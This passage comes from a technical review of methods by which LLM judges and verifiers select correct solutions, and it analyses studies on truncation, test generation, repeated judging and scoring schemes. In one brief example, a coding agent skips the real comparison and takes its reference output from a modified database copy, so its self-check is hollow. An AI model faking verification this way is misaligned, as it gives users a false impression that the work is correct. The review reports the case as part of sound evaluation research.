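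The gain for MiniMax-M2.7 is about nine tasks, and Zou and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±1.4 points without the judge and ±0.9 with it. They tuned the score threshold for this agent on 202 tasks from the same benchmark, but they got a similar gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a fixed threshold. An untrained version of the judge reached 76.9% with MiniMax-M2.7, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training. Training mainly reduced how often the judge requested alternatives, from 12.6% of steps to 3.4%. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small judge.

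These figures don't measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. An agent may solve a task after a poor step or fail after a good one. The training labels are also another model's opinions, and Shen and colleagues' results are a reason to treat such opinions with caution.

### When the prompt is too long for the judge

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had judges predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. Six judges could take in only 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so the researchers truncated longer prompts. The table gives percentage agreement with the developers, first for prompts that fitted and then for truncated ones.

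| Judge | Code completion | Chat | Code edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 42 → 19 | 30 → 16 | 36 → 26 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 47 → 18 | 33 → 22 | 37 → 35 |
| Prometheus 2 | 34 → 21 | 37 → 24 | 28 → 24 |
| Skywork Critic | 49 → 32 | 52 → 51 | 34 → 25 |
| PairRM | 54 → 49 | 53 → 51 | 50 → 46 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 55 → 100 | 46 → 54 | 47 → 43 |

Agreement was lower for truncated prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The 100% probably comes from a very small number of examples.

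The two numbers in each cell come from different examples, so truncation may not have caused the whole drop. Long prompts involve more code, which could make the choice harder even for a judge that receives the whole prompt. A fair test would use a judge that can fit the long prompts and give it each one twice, once in full and once truncated.

The scores also seem to require the right verdict in both orders, so the first four judges would get 25% by guessing. The last two score each candidate separately, so they would get 50%. Some of the drop could therefore come from the order of the candidates affecting verdicts more. For instance, if truncation cuts the end of a prompt, it may remove part of whichever candidate comes second.

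Developers may also prefer code for reasons other than correctness, such as its clarity or how well it fits their file, and other people often disagree with their choices. When annotators judged 30 examples of each kind, their majority choice matched the original developer's in 67% to 83% of examples, depending on the kind.

The end of a mathematics solution is especially informative because it usually contains the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a judge tried to recover the final answer from parts of reasoning traces. For the model QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was always enough. When the judge saw the trace from the beginning instead, it needed at least half of it to recover 75% to 85% of the answers.

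This supports Tan and colleagues' decision to cut the beginning of long responses, at least when the judge can solve the problem. But the test used only traces with correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge could reject a wrong one. The end of a trace may not help with that if the error came earlier. The solutions that answered 576 instead of 1/576, for example, went wrong at the start.

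### When the response runs out of room

Judges don't treat cut-off responses consistently. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) tested four Gemma 4 models on multiple-choice questions. A limit of 256 tokens cut off 65% of the responses to general knowledge questions, and a limit of 512 tokens cut off 57% of the responses to medical ones. The judge, also a Gemma 4 model, could give 0, 1 or 2 points, with 1 meaning partially correct or incomplete.

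Garg and Sagtani report that cut-off responses typically scored 0 or 1, even when the model had found the right answer. Most of these responses contained an answer. A program that searched for the chosen letter found one in at least 88% of each model's general-knowledge responses and 95% of its medical ones. When the program found a letter in the largest model's general-knowledge responses, it was correct 82% of the time, but the judge gave full marks to only 58% of that model's responses. Truncation explains only part of this gap, because the judge also marked down answers for their style and reasoning.

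The judge was more lenient on the medical questions. It gave full marks to about 65% of the responses, averaged over the four models. The limit had cut off 57% of the responses, so at least 22% of all responses were cut off and still got full marks, or at least about two in five of the cut-off ones.

The judges also disagreed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coaching for dental hygiene students. On a scale from 0 to 1, five judges scored 35 responses that had reached the token limit and 365 that had not.

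| Judge | Instruction following: cut off | Instruction following: others | Correctness: cut off | Correctness: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Every judge marked the cut-off responses down for following instructions, by between 0.17 and 0.68. Correctness scores changed much less. The smaller change in correctness may be reasonable, because nearly all of these responses gave their feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they hit the limit. The judges were mostly reacting to this unwanted text rather than a missing answer. No dental expert graded the responses, so there is no way to tell which judge was most accurate.

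Neither study measures pairwise accuracy on code or mathematics. When only one response in a pair is correct, penalizing a response for being cut off would usually help the judge if the incorrect one was cut off, but would hurt if the correct one had already given its answer and was cut off while explaining it. Judges can also be too lenient, as GPT-5.5 was with the responses that stopped mid-reasoning.

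### Half a reasoning trace

Part of a reasoning trace can be enough for a model to write a correct program. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, took traces that four models had written for 866 Python tasks, including writing functions and fixing bugs. They gave Qwen3-32B either the full trace or only the first half and had it write a solution with its own reasoning turned off. Its solutions showed no statistically significant drop in correctness with half the trace, whichever of the four models had written the trace.

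The writer may not have needed the reasoning trace for many of these tasks. On one of the two sets of function-writing tasks, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% without reasoning and 76.5% with it. On the other, it solved 68.1% without reasoning and 69.5% with it. Because reasoning added so little, removing half of the trace was unlikely to produce a significant drop in the share of tasks solved.

Even where the trace did help, writing a program from half of it is a different task from judging it. A model writing the program can correct a mistake in the first half or choose another method. If it repeats the mistake, its program fails, but so would a program written from the full trace, so the comparison shows no drop. A judge has to decide whether the original attempt ended in a correct program, and the original model may have introduced a bug in the half the judge can't see.

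## How much do reference solutions, tests and program runs help the judge?

A judge that only reads code has to work out what the code does, even when it sees a complete candidate. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of judging on real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches (code changes) for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported problems from Python repositories. It then chose one patch per issue using V1-Infer, Singh and colleagues' pairwise comparison method. When choosing, it saw the text of the issue and the patches, but not the rest of the repository, any test results or the record of how it had written the patches.

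The patches chosen by comparison resolved 33.3% of the issues. Scoring each patch separately resolved 28.3%, and always taking the first patch resolved 26.3%, which was 21 fewer issues than comparison. Singh and colleagues suggest that comparison helps the judge tell a patch that repairs the underlying fault from one that only hides the symptom. But a patch often calls functions elsewhere in the repository, and a judge that can't see them has to guess what they do.

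### Asking about outputs instead of programs

Running the code can make the judge's task easier by removing this guesswork. In the first example, candidates A and B look for the largest sum of a run of neighbouring numbers. On the input −3, −1, −2, A returns 0 and B returns −1. A judge that sees these results only has to decide which output is correct, and it doesn't need to read either program.

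The hard part is finding an input on which the programs differ. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) has the judge both find this input and choose the correct output. In the paper's example, the task is to return the length of a string. One of the four candidates does this correctly, one always returns 6, and the other two return the length minus 1 and minus 2.

1. ExPairT-LLM runs all four programs on "Banana" and groups them by output. The correct program and the one that always returns 6 land in the same group.
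2. The judge sees the outputs two at a time (6 or 5, 6 or 4, 5 or 4) and says which is right for "Banana". The group with the most wins goes through.
3. The judge reads the two programs in that group and either says that they are equivalent or names an input on which they differ. It names "Apple".
4. ExPairT-LLM runs both programs on "Apple" to check. They return 5 and 6, so the judge chooses between outputs again and picks 5.

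In the main tests, older models such as Codex and CodeLlama wrote 25 programs per task, and OpenAI's o1-mini was the judge. ExPairT-LLM picked a correct program 13.0 percentage points more often, on average, than the best earlier method, B4, which relies on tests written by a model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, ExPairT-LLM was right 89% to 94% of the time. These figures leave out tasks where all the programs were correct or none were, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

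The judge was better at choosing outputs than at finding inputs. On HumanEval programs from two of the models, o1-mini picked the right outputs in 87% and 96% of comparisons, but found an input on which the programs differed for only 72% and 61% of mixed pairs. A missed difference goes undetected, whereas running the programs reveals when the judge wrongly claims that they differ. Missed differences matter less when the group contains several faulty programs. If the judge compares a correct program with three faulty ones and has an independent 61% chance of finding each difference, it has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.39³) of finding at least one.

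On HumanEval, removing the search for new inputs lowered success by 7.7 points. Letting the largest group win automatically, instead of having the judge choose between outputs, lowered it by 24.6 points. Neither variant has the judge pick the better program just by reading the code, so these results don't show how much running the code improves on reading alone.

Even when the judge knows the outputs, it still has to apply the problem statement to the input. This is easy for an input of three numbers but infeasible for one of 100,000, so small inputs are more useful. Some problems also accept several answers. If the task is to find any path through a maze, two correct programs may return different paths, and a judge that assumes only one can be right will reject a correct program. ExPairT-LLM only works for functions that return a result, and always the same result for the same input, so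 it can't be used on a program whose purpose is to update a database.

### Letting the outputs vote

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model, Agentic Verifier, only to find inputs on which two programs give different outputs. A majority vote then chooses between the outputs. The model gets a problem and two candidate programs. It can run them, look at the results and try again before it writes a short program that generates a test input. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if the two outputs differed, 0 if they matched and -1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

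Agentic Verifier chooses from a pool of programs by examining random pairs of them to produce 512 inputs. Every program runs on every input, and for each input, the programs that return the most common output each get a vote. The table shows the percentage of the time that different methods chose a correct program from 64 written by Qwen3-235B.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Reward model reads the code | Model-written tests | Vote on random inputs | Vote on Agentic Verifier's inputs |
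| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USACO | 75.4 | 73.6 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7 | 74.9 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| OJBench | 37.1 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| CodeForces | 39.7 | 34.4 | 46.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 |

The reward model, which only reads the code, did no better than random choice. But it has only 8 billion parameters and is far weaker than current judges, so the table probably overstates the advantage of running the programs.

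On three of the five benchmarks, the model-written tests did worse than a vote on random inputs, even though the tests include expected outputs, which should make them more informative than inputs alone. Ma and colleagues point out that working out the expected output can be as hard as solving the problem.

A vote fails when most of the programs share a mistake, just as most of the solutions to the HMMT problem gave the same wrong answer, 576. A judge that chooses between outputs can overrule the majority, and the 24.6-point drop in ExPairT-LLM's test suggests that overruling it is often necessary when weak models write the programs.

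Agentic Verifier also found a faulty program that had passed a benchmark's own tests. The task is to repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list, scoring the difference between them each time, and to make the total score as large as possible. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one accepted program returns 159 and another returns 167. The maximum is 159, which comes from removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79, which are neighbours by then (21 + 61 + 77 = 159). The second program is therefore wrong, although the benchmark labels it correct.

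### When a model writes the tests

A bug report seldom defines the correct output for every input, so someone has to define what counts as fixed by writing a test. In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ten patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified and ten scripts meant to reproduce the problem, then ran every script on every patch.

Choosing a patch at random would resolve 45.8% of the issues, and a perfect choice would resolve 69.8%. Taking the patch that passed the most scripts worked better than having Claude read all ten patches and choose. Using the scripts to pick the top three and having Claude choose among those worked better still. In the best version, Claude could also write new tests to distinguish the three patches and see how each one did. This resolved 57.4% of the issues, closing about half the gap between a random and a perfect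 choice, and selection accounted for only 6% of the total cost.

The same approach gained less on patches from five systems. Without the first filter, it scored 66.2%, compared with 60.9% for a random choice and 80.8% for a perfect choice.

Claude first revises each script until it reports an error on the original code, but a script that always reports an error passes this check and then rejects every patch. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore let Claude keep revising the script while it works on the patch, so it can make sure the error disappears once the patch is applied. But if Claude misunderstands the task, the script and the patch can contain the same mistake. For example, the agent that protected the oldest backup instead of the newest may write a faulty test if it believes that sorting puts the newest first. The test would check that the oldest backup survives, so it would pass the faulty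 program and fail a correct one.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks are wrong. Each of 19 models wrote checking programs for 222 agent tasks, given the same instructions and environment as a model solving the task. The researchers then ran these checks on 4,993 prepared solutions. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. For changes to real code repositories, the checks accepted only 40% of the valid solutions on average.

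Most of the false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to a task. For example, two checks for a repair to the plotting library Matplotlib rejected all four valid solutions because the checks did not allow changes to a folder that a valid repair could change. GPT-6 Astra had tested these checks before submitting them, but only on solutions that changed other files.

A check that rejects both candidates does less harm to a comparison than to a single verdict, because it gives no reason to prefer either candidate. When all the models used the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra's checks were the best, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. By the formula for converting such rates into pairwise accuracy, these checks would favour the valid solution in about 81% of pairs with one valid and one invalid solution, with ties broken at random. The weakest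 model's checks would do so in 55%.

A judge should probably give much more weight to a pass on GPT-6 Astra's check than to a failure, because a pass is much stronger evidence. Based on the same rates, a valid solution is about 12 times as likely as an invalid one to pass, whereas an invalid solution is only about three times as likely as a valid one to fail.

### Grading a proof against a reference solution

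A judge can compare a proof written in ordinary language with a solution known to be correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* gave judges an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and asked for a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human grader on pass or fail over 200 proofs, and how much the grading cost.

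| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Cost of 200 gradings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

The top four are too close to rank. gpt-oss-120b averaged 85.1% over four runs, about the same as Claude scored in a single run, and cost a hundredth as much. Judges still need to reason when they have a reference. On a separate sample, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the graders 84% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 72% at its lowest.

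The paper contrasts its results with those of another study, in which cheap judges had no reference and were about 10% less accurate than frontier ones. A reference may therefore partly make up for a cheap judge's weaknesses, but the two studies graded different proofs. Even with a reference, no model agreed with the experts on Trojan-Bench as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, gpt-oss-120b failed 11% of the proofs that human graders had passed and passed 18% of those they had failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stricter, failing 19% and passing 10%. Many of these errors may matter less for choosing between two proofs than for grading one, but the scoring scale is also a problem. Human graders often give an incomplete proof 2 to 5 points, and a judge that can't use those scores has to round to 1 or 6. If it rounds up, the incomplete proof may tie with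 a nearly perfect one.

A reference can also mislead a judge when the candidate takes another route. Suppose the reference proof that 24 divides p² − 1, for every prime p above 3, relies on p − 1 and p + 1 being consecutive even numbers. A candidate might instead argue as follows:

1. Every prime above 3 has the form 6k + 1 or 6k − 1.
2. Squaring and subtracting 1 gives p² − 1 = 12k(3k ± 1).
3. If k is odd, then 3k ± 1 is even, so k(3k ± 1) is even whatever k is.
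4. Therefore 24 divides p² − 1.

This proof is complete, but it never mentions consecutive even numbers. A judge that checks for each step of the reference may mark it as missing the main idea. In a mixed pair, this matters most when the incorrect proof follows the reference closely and the correct one doesn't. The rejection rates above don't separate proofs that follow the reference from those that don't, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

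### Scoring a solution by what it teaches

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* proposes a method that doesn't need a reference for the problem itself. Consequence-Based Utility gives a model one candidate solution as a worked example, then asks it to solve related problems whose answers are known. The candidate's score is

utility = correct attempts at the related problems / all attempts at them.

Suppose the original problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3, and the related one is to count those from 1 to 200 that are divisible by 3 or 5 (66 + 40 − 13 = 93). The first candidate solution subtracts the numbers counted twice, and the second does not. If the model solves the related problem in six of eight attempts after reading the first candidate and in three of eight after reading the second, the candidates' utilities are 0.75 and 0.375.

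The researchers tested the method on research-level problems written by mathematicians, each with four correct and five incorrect model-written solutions. They compared it with using the same model as an ordinary judge, giving both methods 64 calls per solution. The table shows how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, with partial credit for ties.

| Model | Ordinary judging | Consequence-Based Utility |
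| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 69.5% | 71.4% |

The difference was larger for solutions written by the mathematicians, who often write tersely. Gpt-oss-120b as an ordinary judge scored the expert's solution above the average incorrect one on 49% of problems, while Consequence-Based Utility did so on 83%.

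However, usefulness is an imperfect sign of correctness, because a solution with the right method and a slip in the last line may be as useful as a correct one, and a correct solution that explains little may not be useful at all. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, only 52% of the correct model-written solutions had above-average utility for their problem, but no more than 14% of the incorrect ones did. When used as an ordinary judge, the same model gave above-average scores to far more solutions of both kinds. A simple classifier that used both utility and the judge's score correctly predicted whether a solution was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% using the judge's score alone.

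The related problems must also be the right difficulty. If the model can solve them anyway, or can't solve them at all, it makes no difference which candidate it reads. On contest problems, ordinary judging with gpt-oss-20b ranked solutions better than utility did (69.1% against 64.0%). On two sets of harder problems drawn from research papers, utility scored 62.0% and 69.8%, while ordinary judging scored 51.3% and 48.8%, although language models supplied the correctness labels for those sets. Good related problems can also be expensive, as the mathematicians received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions.

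### Verdicts and certificates

When a judge calls a solution wrong, a user has to trust the judge or check the solution again. A failed test can be easier to check. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with failed tests on word problems such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. A language model turns each problem into a formulation, the equations and limits that a solver program needs.

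The tests change a number in the problem, solve it again and check whether the result moves in a possible direction. For instance, a larger budget can't raise the lowest cost, because the old plan is still allowed. In one report, raising the budget from 200 to 401 increased the lowest cost from 3,540 to 3,890, so the formulation must be wrong. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the solver.

The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct formulations. They caught 56% of the main types of error that Li and Hai inserted, but they cannot detect some errors on their own. A formulation that leaves out a limit can still respond sensibly to every number it does use, so the tests detect the omission only if they have a separate list of the required limits.

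DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 5,769 formulations written by a small Qwen model and caught 96.5% of the wrong ones. It also rejected 35.6% of those that gave the right optimal value. Some of these rejections may be correct, because a faulty formulation can reach the right value by accident.

In this more realistic setting, the tests also flagged 16.1% of the formulations with the right value. A language model first had to label the numbers in each word problem as budgets, requirements, costs and so on, and a wrong label makes a test check for the wrong response. Li and Hai examined 155 of the flagged formulations and found real defects in 23%. The other 77% were flagged because of labelling mistakes. A certificate therefore shows only that the formulation conflicts with one reading of the problem, and that reading may be wrong.

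The judge was nevertheless better at choosing between formulations. On one benchmark with eight formulations per problem, it chose a correct one 43.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for a majority vote among those that passed a more lenient version of the tests and 36.8% for a random choice. Picking a correct formulation whenever there was one would have reached 50.6%. In a smaller trial with 108 inserted errors of detectable kinds, the judge caught 105 and the tests caught only one more. But the tests provided certificates for 63 of the errors, which a user could act on without relying on the judge.

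## Do repeated judgments or different judges remove the errors?

Someone without tests or a reference solution can still ask the judge again, or ask a different judge. Asking again helps if the judge makes a mistake only some of the time. It can't do much about a mistake as consistent as the one in the HMMT problem, where gpt-oss-20b gave full marks in 19 of 20 separate calls to a solution that answered 576.

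### How often verdicts change

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority verdict. The average was 23.6% for about half the questions and 2.9% for the rest. On the three coding questions, the average was 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini.

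Verdicts on mixed pairs probably change less often than they did in this study. Both answers here were good, averaging more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately, so there was often no clear winner. The order of the answers also varied between calls, which may have caused some of the changes.

The randomness comes partly from a setting called temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from the most probable next token. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, so identical calls should give identical verdicts. In practice, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell only to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to small numerical differences between runs.

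*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a similar level of instability in a larger test on chat responses, using ten runs of a fixed version of the judge at temperature 0. On average, two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. All ten runs gave the same verdict in about 87% of comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected of two coin tosses.

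Taking the majority of repeated verdicts makes the result more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the judge's own 50-verdict majority 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 verdicts matched it 95% of the time. But the 50-verdict majority can be wrong, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed that majority in 5 of 20 cases.

### Splitting the ranking error

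Buvanesh and colleagues separate the errors that repetition can remove from those it can't. For each mixed pair, let p be the probability that the judge misranks it, meaning that the incorrect candidate scores at least as high as the correct one. The expected ranking error is the average of p over all mixed pairs:

ranking error = (sum of p over all mixed pairs) / (correct candidates × incorrect candidates).

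In the HMMT example, 45 of the 128 solutions were correct and 83 were not, which makes 45 × 83 = 3,735 mixed pairs. The paper's first formula divides only by the number of correct solutions, evidently a slip, because a later formula includes the number of incorrect ones too.

To split the error, let Z be 1 if the judge misranks a pair and 0 if it doesn't. The average of Z is p. A perfect judge would have an average of 0, so the judge's bias on this pair is p. The variance of Z is the average of Z² minus the square of the average of Z. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² is the same as Z, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Therefore

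p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Variance is highest when p is 0.5 and disappears when p is 0 or 1. A judge that misranks a pair every time has no variance on that pair, only bias.

Suppose the judge misranks one mixed pair with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. The table shows what happens if the majority of nine independent verdicts replaces a single verdict.

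| | One verdict | Majority of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of misranking the easier pair | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of misranking the harder pair | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average squared bias | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Average variance | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Ranking error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The majority vote makes the verdicts steadier, but the judge is wrong just as often. Repeated judgments reduce the total error only if they help on more pairs than they hurt. With three pairs like the easier one and one like the harder one, the same majority vote would lower the ranking error from 0.40 to 0.30. More votes would bring the error closer to 0.25, the share of pairs on which the judge is usually wrong, but never below it.

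A judge may have to guess if the summaries it sees leave out the difference between two candidates. It then misranks the pair half the time, and so does a majority vote of nine guesses.

Wrong labels also add to the measured bias, because a judge that consistently rejects a faulty program labelled "correct" will appear to be consistently wrong.

### What remains after 20 rounds of SCORPIO

SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, is simple:

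1. It shuffles the candidates and divides them into groups of four. A pool of 128 candidates makes 32 groups.
2. The judge reads all four solutions in a group in one prompt, compares them, and rates each from 1 to 10.
3. SCORPIO shuffles the candidates again and repeats the scoring with new groups.
4. It averages each candidate's ratings and picks the candidate with the highest average.

Shuffling changes each candidate's opponents and position in the prompt, so an order effect adds noise to the ratings instead of always favouring the same candidate. Averaging can reduce that noise.

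Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with pointwise scoring and V1-Infer, using gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, each judging 128 of its own solutions per problem. On HMMT and a set of logic puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the better of the other two methods. On LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods had about the same best accuracy.

To measure bias and variance, they ran the whole scoring procedure 20 times and counted how often each mixed pair came out in the wrong order. They estimated the bias from the squares of these frequencies and corrected for chance variation in the counts, which would otherwise make the estimate slightly too high.

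After 20 rounds of scoring, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and benchmark. Going from 10 rounds to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that squared bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds, although this estimate relies on extending a fitted curve.

Repetition can raise bias's share of the error without making the judge worse. In the two-pair example, the share rises from 58% to 82% only because the verdicts become steadier. More importantly, the bias itself fell over the first few rounds and then almost stopped falling. It fell at first because averaging corrects pairs where the correct solution has the higher expected rating but sometimes loses by chance. The pairs that remain wrong are mostly those where the judge tends to rate the incorrect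 solution higher.

Selection accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. This average includes the puzzles, so the gap for code and mathematics alone may differ.

Persistent errors matter more in larger pools. When gpt-oss-20b chose with V1-Infer, enlarging the pool from 8 candidates to 128 improved selection only modestly and roughly doubled the gap to pass@N, to about 11 points on both LiveCodeBench v6 and HMMT. Suppose a pool has one correct solution, and each incorrect one has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake that makes the judge always prefer it to the correct one. The chance that the pool contains such a mistake is then 7% with 8 candidates and 72% with 128.

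Repeated scoring still works well against mistakes that the judge can recognise. Buvanesh and colleagues tested it within Recursive Self-Aggregation, a method in which a model repeatedly combines its solutions into new ones. On one programming problem, some responses tried to call an unavailable tool instead of giving a complete program. The share of such responses grew from 5.8% in the first pool to 40% in the last, because the model copied the behaviour from the solutions it was combining. Keeping only the half with the best SCORPIO scores after each round almost eliminated these responses and raised final accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

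### Reading the probabilities behind a score

When a judge writes a score, it picks one number, but the model has calculated a probability for every number it could have written. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use all of these probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 20, the expected score is

expected score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 20 × p₂₀,

where p₁ is the probability of a 1, p₂ the probability of a 2, and so on. Suppose that, for one candidate, the judge gives a 90% probability to a score of 20 and 10% to 19, and for another it gives 60% to 20 and 40% to 19. An ordinary judge that writes its most probable score gives both a 20. The expected scores are 19.9 and 19.6, so they don't tie.

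The method can also average expected scores over repeated judgments and over separate criteria. For coding agents, Kwok and colleagues use three criteria:

- whether the attempt meets all the requirements of the task
- whether the final output is what the task calls for
- whether the logs and tool outputs are free of signs of failure

They tested each of these changes on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading two trajectories at a time. The figures are pairwise accuracies.

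| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeated judgments | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

A scale with only one level couldn't separate any candidates, so "1 level" presumably means using only the most probable score. With a sample of 200 attempts, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Using three criteria also takes three times as many judgments, so some of the gain may come from repetition. But separate criteria can correct mistakes that repetition can't, because they direct the judge to evidence it might otherwise ignore.

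In one task, an agent had to make a database query faster without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. In the other, it stopped waiting and took its reference output from a modified copy of the database, and its new query failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the problem but described it as minor.

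In 100 judgments on a scale from 1 to 5, the ordinary scores rated the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores on the same scale rated the correct attempt higher 69 times and the faulty one higher 31 times, and a 20-level scale improved this to 77 and 23. If ties were broken at random, the ordinary scores would be right 56% of the time, so the expected scores did add information. Averaging all 100 ordinary scores would also give the right answer for this pair, because they never rated the faulty attempt higher.

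Expected scores didn't have the same advantage with GPT-5.5, whose public interface doesn't provide token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.5's reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the probabilities of Gemini's scores. They counted ties as failures. The fourth column below shows GPT-5.5's accuracy recalculated with half the ties counted as correct.

| Judgments averaged | GPT-5.5's own scores | Ties | Own scores, ties split evenly | Gemini's expected scores |
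| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.5's own scores were as accurate as the expected scores when ties were split evenly. Averaging 16 judgments instead of using one then raised accuracy by only about a point, because most of the apparent gain from repetition came from breaking ties. After 16 judgments, both methods were still wrong on nearly a fifth of the pairs.

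A judge with this level of accuracy can still be useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, which raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 and reached 78.2%, only 1.4 points higher than always choosing the Claude attempt (76.8%).

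### Which candidates to compare

When there are too many pairs to compare them all, the choice of pairs may affect the result. V1-Infer's tournament matches candidates with similar scores. Singh and colleagues found that it picked a correct program for 76.3% of the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 72.5% when they paired programs at random, a difference of five problems. In both cases, gpt-oss-20b made 48 comparisons among 16 programs.

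Buvanesh and colleagues used the same model and problems but 128 programs per problem, and found no overall advantage for the tournament. They compared V1-Infer with a version of SCORPIO that grouped solutions into random pairs, so the judge always read two at a time. Random pairing reduced variance faster on both code and mathematics. V1-Infer had lower bias on code, and SCORPIO had lower bias on mathematics. With larger budgets, SCORPIO's total ranking error was similar to or lower than V1-Infer's.

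They suggest that candidates with similar scores are harder to compare, so the verdicts are less consistent. Singh and colleagues prefer such pairs because the judge should learn more from them than from pairs with an obvious winner. Both claims can be true, in which case a tournament would settle some difficult pairs but add noise to others.

The two studies also used different measures. Ranking error counts every mixed pair equally, while selection accuracy depends only on which program comes first, so the tournament could put a correct program first more often without ranking the others any better. SCORPIO averages ratings, whereas V1-Infer uses a weighted win rate, which depends more on the strength of the opponents. The test by Buvanesh and colleagues therefore changed both the pairing and the scoring rule.

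Kwok and colleagues use another design, which they call a Probabilistic Pivot Tournament:

1. It arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which helps cancel order effects.
2. It selects the candidates with the best results so far, called pivots.
3. It compares every candidate with every pivot and picks the one with the best average result.

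They tested it on 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time:

| Method | Comparisons | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1-Infer, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1-Infer, best result | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| V1-Infer, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5% |
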